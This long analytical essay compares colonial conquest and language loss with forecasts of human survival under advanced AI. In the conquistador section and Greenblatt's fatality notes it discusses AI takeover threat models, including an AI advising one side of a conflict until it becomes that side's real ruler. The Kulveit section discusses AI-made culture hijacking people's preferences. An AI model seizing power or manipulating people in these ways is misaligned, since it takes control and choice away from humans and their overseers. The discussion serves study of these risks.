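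The study allows a rough estimate of ordinary loss. If the number of languages fell at a constant rate from somewhere between 20,000 and 75,000 to 7,500 over 2,000 years, then 11 to 23 per cent would disappear in any 230-year period. At that rate, Australia would have lost 27 to 58 of its 250 languages between 1788 and 2018, but about 130 went out of use. The estimate is probably too high for Australia, because the worldwide average includes the colonial period and Australia had no empires before 1788. However, new languages hide some of the losses in the worldwide total, which makes the estimate lower. Colonisation is therefore still needed to explain most of the Australian loss.

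Earlier empires provide more cases, as well as background, for a forecast about meeting a stronger society. As Blasi says in Scientific American's *Humanity’s ‘golden age’ of language may have occurred 2,000 years ago*, "It takes much less than a colonial powerhouse to destroy linguistic diversity". But most of the languages that Rome or Han China displaced left no records, so nobody can count them individually.

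### How writers on AI use colonial contact

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to answer a different question, whether a small force can take over a much larger society. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers. None of them had overwhelming technology, and all relied on local allies. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system might take over with only a modest advantage, perhaps by advising one side in a human conflict and gradually becoming that side's real ruler.

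Readers objected that smallpox was a major cause of the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting the lesson to times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. The Portuguese case supports him because plague played no part in it, but Afonso took only ports and did not conquer the surrounding empires. Both conquests of whole empires took place during epidemics.

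Three chosen successes can show that such a takeover is possible, but not how often attempts succeed. At a talk that became *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, someone asked about conquistadors who failed. Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. They belong in the count only if they met an empire they could have conquered.

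In the same talk he described takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies. One respondent disputed how complete the conquests were, on much the same grounds as Lockhart and Restall: the Spanish ruled through local elites and took an extremely long time to establish direct control. The respondent added that the last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933. A forecaster who measures survival by self-government could therefore record the Nahua as a loss in 1521 or as a survival in 1700. Kokotajlo's side still has a good answer, which is that people preparing for AI need to know when resistance stopped being realistic, which can be long before the conqueror has complete control.

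In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* (2026), Claire Zabel compares Mexico, Australia and New Zealand to ask what the weaker side could have done, drawing on a historical novel, some further reading and conversations with AI models. Zabel thinks the Māori fared badly under the British but better than Aboriginal Australians. The Māori quickly acquired guns through trade, built strong fortifications and had chiefs with whom the British could negotiate. The British also settled New Zealand about 50 years after Australia, when their treatment of Aboriginal people had become an embarrassment. The Treaty of Waitangi preserved some Māori land rights, although the Māori gave up far more sovereignty in its English version than in its Māori one.

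From these cases Zabel suggests that a weaker society does better if it coordinates well, adopts the newcomers' technology, learns how they think and can make conquest difficult without provoking reprisals. This is a sensible way to adjust a base rate, but the comparison of Australia with New Zealand involves more possible causes than outcomes, so it cannot show which causes mattered. The ranking also depends on the measure. The Māori kept more land and political cohesion than Aboriginal Australians, yet by the 1970s few Māori children were learning their language at home. Zabel's main conclusion is that even with centuries of hindsight, it is unclear what Moctezuma should have done.

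### What does not carry over to AI

Peoples that lost their languages under colonial rule took up other human languages. Their children still grew up among people who talked, joked and prayed together, which is how the Irish and the Yurok could outlast the everyday use of their languages. AI systems can already converse in many human languages, so people need not learn a new one to deal with them. That raises the estimate for widely spoken languages, but it may not help small ones, which the systems handle less well. If AI systems displaced human customs, though, another human way of life might not replace them, so losing a given percentage of customs could be more serious than the same percentage in a colonial count.

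Much of the high survival rate by descent comes from children of mixed parentage, as among the Taíno and the Aboriginal Tasmanians. Freitas-Groff similarly does not count the absorption of earlier human species through interbreeding as extinction. Humans cannot have children with AI systems, which lowers the estimate for survival by descent. Mixed families were also a common route to assimilation, so their absence raises the estimate for survival of a separate human identity.

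Conquerors often needed workers. Zabel argued that the Spanish wanted gold and forced labour, though a commenter on Zabel's post thought they mainly wanted trade and recognition of their king. Forced labour was brutal, but the need for it gave the Spanish a reason to keep people alive and to leave Nahua councils in place to organise the work. The outcome was worse in Tasmania, where settlers wanted land for sheep more than they wanted Aboriginal workers. AI systems that could do all the work themselves would have less reason to preserve people or their institutions, which lowers the estimates for descent and self-government. The effect would be smaller while the systems still depended on people to build and run power stations and chip factories. The estimate for language rises slightly, because the need to earn wages in English or Spanish was one reason parents stopped using their own languages.

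Unintended epidemics caused many of the deaths in the Americas and Australia. AI systems carry no germs, so the estimate for descent should rise, unless someone uses AI to make a pathogen. Humans also build and train AI systems, whereas conquered peoples had no say in how their conquerors were brought up. This raises every estimate to the extent that training gives the systems the aims their makers intended, but colonial history is no evidence of how often it will.

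## Deciding what would count as human survival under advanced AI

Anyone who uses a colonial base rate to forecast human survival under advanced AI must first say what humans would have to keep to count as surviving. Writers on AI risk disagree about that, much as Kulveit and the commenter did about the Xhosa. Most of their answers use one of three standards.

- Bodies: people go on living. This corresponds to measuring a people's survival by descent.
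- Control: people still decide what happens to them, as under the measure by self-government.
- Values and ways of life: people keep and pass on what they care about and how they live, as under the measure by language and custom.

### Whether humans go on living

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes between deaths, extinction and loss of power, which people often conflate. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he supposes that AI systems have seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He guesses that in that case about half the people alive at the time would die, averaged over the possibilities, but puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent.

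The estimate for extinction combines three causes. AI systems might kill everyone to take or keep power (about 5 per cent), their industry might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect (15 per cent), or they might have picked up aims in training that amount to killing people (4 per cent). If humans do not become extinct, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of them to die, so the expected share of deaths is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

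The 15 per cent would be much higher if sparing people took a large share of the AI systems' resources. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a faint motive to keep people alive might be enough. He puts the chance of such a motive at 85 per cent and the chance that it would fail to protect people at 20 per cent, so the chance that it exists and works is about 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8). One reader followed the same reasoning but put the chance that AI systems would care at all at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which makes extinction the most likely result. No data can settle which guess is better, and Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort.

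Colonial history gives some reason to doubt that a powerful group will spare a weaker one just because it would lose little by doing so. The British Empire would have lost almost nothing by leaving Aboriginal Tasmanians enough land to live on, but particular settlers wanted that land for their sheep. Greenblatt allows that something similar could happen if many AI systems were competing and could not coordinate, because any system that made room for people might fall behind the others.

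His standard is also not purely physical, though it may look that way. He counts people as dead if AI systems rewire them, without their informed consent, into wildly different people who approve of their new rulers. He does not count them as dead if they agree to have their minds copied into computers, or call it extinction if humans knowingly choose to die out or become something else. These rules protect the values of people alive at the time of the takeover. They would not cover most of the losses in the colonial record, where languages disappeared because children grew up differently from their parents, without anyone having to change an adult's mind.

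### Whether humans still decide

An existential risk, in the loosest use of the term, is a risk that humanity does not survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, distinguish four outcomes that people might have in mind:

- extinction, in which no human life remains
- near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years
- loss of autonomy, in which AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny
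- loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives

Under one definition, humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct or loses its autonomy, but not if it only loses control. By this definition, a conquered people survived if its members could still choose their work, marriages and religion. But rulers rarely limit their political control to politics. Colonial governments used it to run schools, and the schools affected what lives the next generation could imagine choosing.

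*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that nothing can adequately compensate people for losing their autonomy. During the American Civil War, slave owners defended slavery by saying that some slaves were happy and had food and shelter in return for their freedom. The article rejects this defense and describes a free person as someone who is not subject to another's arbitrary power. By this description, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and people ruled by AI systems would be unfree even if the systems never interfered in their private lives. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, however, would say that humanity had survived in that case.

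Leaders of the largest AI companies argued over a similar question in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view often begin with self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people have good reason to drive much less. If AI systems also become better than humans at curing diseases and preventing disasters, they say, more people will die if humans keep making those decisions.

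Mills cites past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. Amodei has also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

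Amodei replied on the day the report appeared. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He complained that the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said automation might have to slow down or stop in some cases, including when AI helps build the next generation of AI without enough human supervision. He thought his rivals were using phrases about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Axios, which had published the report, stood by it.

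Governing is different from completing a task, but enough completed tasks can add up to government. If AI systems draft the laws, advise the ministers who vote on them, manage the budget and write the news, members of parliament keep their formal power but may be unable to judge what they are approving. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Members of a future council might keep their seats but lack the understanding of how their town works that Nahua councillors had under Spanish rule.

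Some people who expect a handover of control to AI do not welcome it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation a "silent consensus". In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he explains that people in the industry share the intuition that a handover is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus, and later published the lecture as a statement of his own views, not OpenAI's. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he put physical survival ahead of human control and thought AI rule much better than everyone dying, the only alternative he saw.

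Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, sees one alternative to a handover, which is not to build superintelligent AI at all, and thinks every other alternative is either worse or too unstable to last. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that despite the disavowal, it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Whether people could reverse a handover once it had begun matters more here than what one executive privately believes.

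Two questions that help separate forced from voluntary language loss also help to judge whether a country is handing decisions to AI systems by choice. The first is what would happen to the country if it refused to hand over more of them. If its economy or army would fall hopelessly behind, its citizens have about as much choice as parents who had to raise their children in English to keep them fed. The second is who controls the information voters would need to take a decision back.

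### Whether human values and ways of life continue

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Firms needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and stories needed people to tell them. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence weakens, and voting and consumer choice may weaken too. People might lose power only relative to AI systems while growing richer, or lose it so completely that they struggle to meet their basic needs. The article compares what could happen to human culture with the position of Indigenous cultures in North America.

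*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people steadily lose power. The criticism is fair, because people who are losing influence often notice and resist. In a survey Castro mentions, 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. But Indigenous peoples also resisted, in some places for centuries, so resistance makes a steady decline less certain without ruling it out.

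Kulveit's essay *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* develops the cultural part of this argument. It treats ideas as things that vary, spread at different rates and pass from one carrier to another.

1. Until now every idea has needed human brains to carry it. This has set limits that people hardly notice. No cake recipe is millions of words long, for example, and none kills the cook.
2. The same limit applies to ideologies. A belief that destroys the community holding it tends to disappear too, just as a virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly.
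3. The limit fails when a virus lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another. Nothing then prevents it from being deadly to the second species, because it does not depend on that species to spread.
4. AI systems can now store ideas, alter them and pass them on. A culture that spread mainly among AI systems could therefore be very bad for humans and still flourish.

Kulveit's example of AI systems passing on an idea is Google's AI advising people in 2024 to add glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would not slide off. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when recommending glue. This shows that a bad idea can pass from AI to people and back. People caught this mistake at once, but a more appealing bad idea would be harder to catch.

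Kulveit expects ideas that persuade people to put resources into spreading them through AI, an outcome he thinks is more likely than mass suicide. In the comments he adds other possibilities, such as people spending their lives in machines that give them pleasure, or an AI-made culture that gradually restricts their freedom to protect them from harm. He thinks losing power this way would probably feel fine, because the culture would include an explanation of why it was moral progress.

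One commenter objected that most of the world's ideas do not need Xhosa brains either, so by the same reasoning they should have evolved to be as bad for the Xhosa as possible. Another asked why such ideas would be hostile to people rather than "merely indifferent".

The second commenter is right that nothing in Kulveit's argument favours ideas that harm humans for the sake of it. But indifference can do great damage when two groups want the same land. The ideas that spread among British settlers in Tasmania did not depend on Aboriginal people to carry them, and one of them was that a few thousand Aboriginal people could reasonably make way for sheep. Elsewhere, settlers whose ideas depended no more on Indigenous carriers came to believe in treaties and land rights. This suggests that ideas can come to justify great cruelty to people who do not carry them, though they need not. The comparison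 with the modern Xhosa is also less reassuring than it seems, because laws and moral ideas that protect people in general protect the Xhosa too. Ideas that no longer needed human carriers might not include such protection.

A further objection is that people have always changed their values. Scheffler and Patten both accept that a culture can change enormously and still continue, and the economist Robin Hanson applies a similar idea to AI. In his 2023 essay *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*, he argues that people who dread AI with different values mostly dread the future itself. Each generation differs from the one before, and given enough time our biological descendants would probably have values as strange to us as any AI's. A devout villager of 1500 would find much of modern life appalling, but few people today think humanity failed to survive the change.

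*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a post on LessWrong, recalls that when critics are horrified by a future of unconscious machines, Hanson asks whether they oppose all change. Preventing such a future would take an authority powerful enough to police every being that can copy itself, and that authority might also prevent a lot of interesting and valuable change. The post grants that this is an absurd amount of power, and concludes that the problem is real but hard to solve.

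Change under AI is more worrying than the changes since 1500 for two reasons, the first of which is speed. In the post's scenario, AI systems begin fairly friendly, live alongside a protected Earth, and then compete for resources over what amounts to thousands of years of their own history. Only decades would pass for humans, so people born before the change would live to see its results. The post's guess is that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years.

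The other difference is who passes values on. The villager's descendants changed their minds under the influence of parents, priests, teachers and books written by humans. If AI tutors and companions mostly raised children, human culture would fail Patten's test even if the children ended up with fairly traditional opinions. Hanson's argument is strongest against people who want the future to share their present values, and weaker against those who only want humans to keep deciding what to teach. Hanson himself has more recently warned that human culture is drifting in harmful directions, and gives falling birth rates as one sign.

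### Whether successors could be "us"

All three standards assume that the survivors would be human, but several well-known definitions of existential risk do not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk of destroying "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtailing its potential. AI systems built on Earth would presumably qualify if they were intelligent enough to count as alive. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines it by the loss of humanity's long-term potential, but says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans bring into being. Hilary Greaves, who uses a similar definition, does not think it would matter in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species.

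Sauchelli points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that these writers seldom explain who "we" are. The two main theories are animalism and the psychological approach. Animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism, so no machine could be one of us. On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, which persists through continuity of memory, character and intentions. On this view, if a mind could run on a computer, some AI systems might be among us, perhaps with unusual abilities.

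Sauchelli tests the theories with an imagined case in which the environment collapses and people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. An animalist has to call this extinction, even if everyone keeps their memories and friendships. Many people who worry about existential risk would not, which suggests they think of humanity as a collection of minds. Sauchelli still doubts that present AI systems could be some of us, because it is unclear whether a machine could have our kind of consciousness.

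Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives human bodies more weight. She defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because people may care that creatures like themselves carry on. Sauchelli does not think this reason is good enough to guide policy. But it resembles the reason Appiah's paid islanders would not comfort anyone in Quebec.

In *Human Extinction* (2023), the historian and philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes between kinds of extinction. In "terminal extinction", our species disappears forever. In "final extinction", it disappears and leaves no successors. In "normative extinction", it has successors, but they lack something essential to what we value, such as consciousness. The terms are useful because someone who says that humanity must not become extinct may mean only that it must have successors. Torres strongly criticizes people who would accept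 the end of our species as long as it had successors.

Some people in technology openly accept that digital beings may succeed humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) discusses a report that Larry Page, a founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. It also quotes a website of the effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from reward, said in a 2025 interview that succession to digital or augmented intelligence is inevitable. He reasoned that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will go beyond human intelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually hold the most power. He suggested that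 people could regard these successors as their offspring. Even if his forecast is correct, it does not show that the result would be good, just as the British Empire's power did not justify what it did.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, are more cautious. They think humans have great intrinsic value and should try to avoid extinction. If a slow disaster such as climate change made it unavoidable, they would want humanoid robots to carry on some of what was valuable, with an algorithm helping to choose which human characteristics to copy. They even consider that an AI system that had destroyed humanity might be a kind of "super-successor", since people made and educated it and it would contain much of what they had been and done. That goes too far. Spanish contains many Taíno words, but this doesn't make the Spanish Empire the Taíno's successor in any sense that should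 have consoled them.

Astral Codex Ten argues that acceptable successors would be conscious, be distinct individuals, and care about things like art and philosophy. A system that filled the galaxy with paperclips would meet none of these conditions. But the essay argues that something would still be missing even if successors met them all. If advanced and cultured aliens were coming to kill everyone, people would be right to fight them, and it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The essay considers AI successors most acceptable if they do not replace people by force.

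Measuring survival by self-identification raises a different problem, because it also requires existing members to accept a newcomer. AI systems trained on human writing might well describe themselves as the next generation of humanity. Living people could accept or reject that claim, but once they had all died, only the AI systems would be left to judge whether they belonged.

### Four futures under the three standards

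In the first of four invented futures, AI systems run every government and company well. People are healthy and rich, and keep their festivals and religions, but cannot change any important decision. Mills reports that Musk describes a similar future, saying people will be "like pet Labradors".

In another, AI systems take power and only 100,000 people live through it. The systems leave them an island, where they run their own council and bring up their children in their own languages.

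In the third future, people die out without violence because they have fewer and fewer children. Conscious AI systems continue to play human music, argue about human philosophy and call themselves human.

In the last case, people hold free elections and can overrule any AI system. Over several generations, AI-made films, friends and arguments persuade nearly all of them to spend their lives in machines that produce pleasure, and they stop caring about children, work or one another.

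| Future | Bodies | Control | Values and ways of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable people with no say | Yes | No | Yes at first, but AI systems may shape later generations |
| An island reserve | Yes, though nearly everyone died | Only on the island, and only while AI systems allow it | Yes for the islanders' cultures, no for most others |
| AI heirs | No | No, unless the heirs count as human | Perhaps |
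| Voters in pleasure machines | Yes | Yes on paper | No, judged by present values |

Published definitions disagree about these cases. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would count the comfortable people as survivors if their personal choices were still meaningful, but not the islanders if their numbers stayed so low, because they count near-extinction as a failure to survive. Greenblatt would say the islanders had escaped extinction. Under Bostrom's definition, the AI heirs could fare better than the comfortable people, because the heirs might fulfil the potential of intelligent life while the comfortable people had permanently lost most of theirs. Someone who gives a single probability of human survival could be using any of these definitions.

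The voters are the hardest case, and people who take gradual disempowerment seriously disagree about it. In the discussion of Kulveit's essay, a commenter in Belgium imagined a future in which the country still had police, property and elections. The commenter agreed that many people would use their resources badly by their own standards, but thought this was a matter of degree and hardly a catastrophe. Kulveit would answer that police and elections do not help people whose preferences have been hijacked. Both need a way to tell persuasion from hijacking. One possible test is whether people would still endorse what they had come to want if they knew how the films and friends were designed.

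A forecaster would do best to publish a separate estimate for each standard, and to state in advance how many people must live, which decisions they must control and who may carry on their values. If only one standard can have priority, there is a good case for control. People who still have control can change their way of life and later change it back, and they can try to protect their lives, while people without it, even if comfortable, depend on their rulers' continued goodwill. The employee Teslo met would answer that people must be alive to use control. That is true, but it supports handing over control only if he is also right that there is no other way to stay alive.

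### What AI is doing to small languages

AI systems already affect some cultures more than others, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 points in both directions.

Bird (2026), in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, argues that language models worsen the loss of languages by producing a flood of attention-grabbing material in dominant languages, which crowds out local languages and draws people away from local life. Bird doesn't think better multilingual models can solve the problem, because there will never be enough data to build reliable ones for most small languages, most of which have no standard writing system. The article is a policy argument based on other people's research and contains no new measurements. Its point that most people are multilingual, and already use a few dozen widely spoken languages to find information and earn a living, could be mildly reassuring. An AI system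 that speaks Swahili or English need not replace the language they use at home, unless children begin talking to it there instead of to their grandparents.

An experiment reported in 2025 by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha at Cornell University gives more direct evidence of narrowing. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short pieces on cultural topics, some with suggestions from an AI and some without. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans, and tended to offer Western examples such as pizza and Christmas. Everyone wrote in English, so the experiment measured a change in style, not the loss of a language. Newer models may also behave differently.

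Poor machine translation can also damage the written record of a small language. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, and that a growing number of them had used translation software. The edition's administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked for it to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. AI developers train their systems on Wikipedia, so those systems could learn from the bad Greenlandic and produce more of it.

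In November 2025, Meta released speech-recognition software that covers more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no such system had handled before. It could save months of work for a community that has many recordings of its elders to transcribe. But reviving a language takes more than transcripts, because adults still need to speak it to children.

The broadest claim of harm, and the least supported, comes from *Is there a looming Cultural Omnicide?* The LessWrong post warns that about 90 per cent of human culture could die soon because it is missing from AI training data. Its main example is the Marubo of the Brazilian Amazon, whose young people are said to have stopped learning body painting within nine months of getting satellite internet. A commenter pointed out that the Marubo were suing The New York Times over its article about them. Even if the description is accurate,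 phones and short videos caused the change, not language models.

None of this work shows whether AI has made parents less likely to pass on a small language. Any such change may take a generation to appear in census data.

Even a clear answer would settle little about humanity as a whole. AI systems could cause the loss of thousands of small languages while humans remained firmly in charge of their own affairs. They could also run every government while translating perfectly into every language and helping each one gain speakers.
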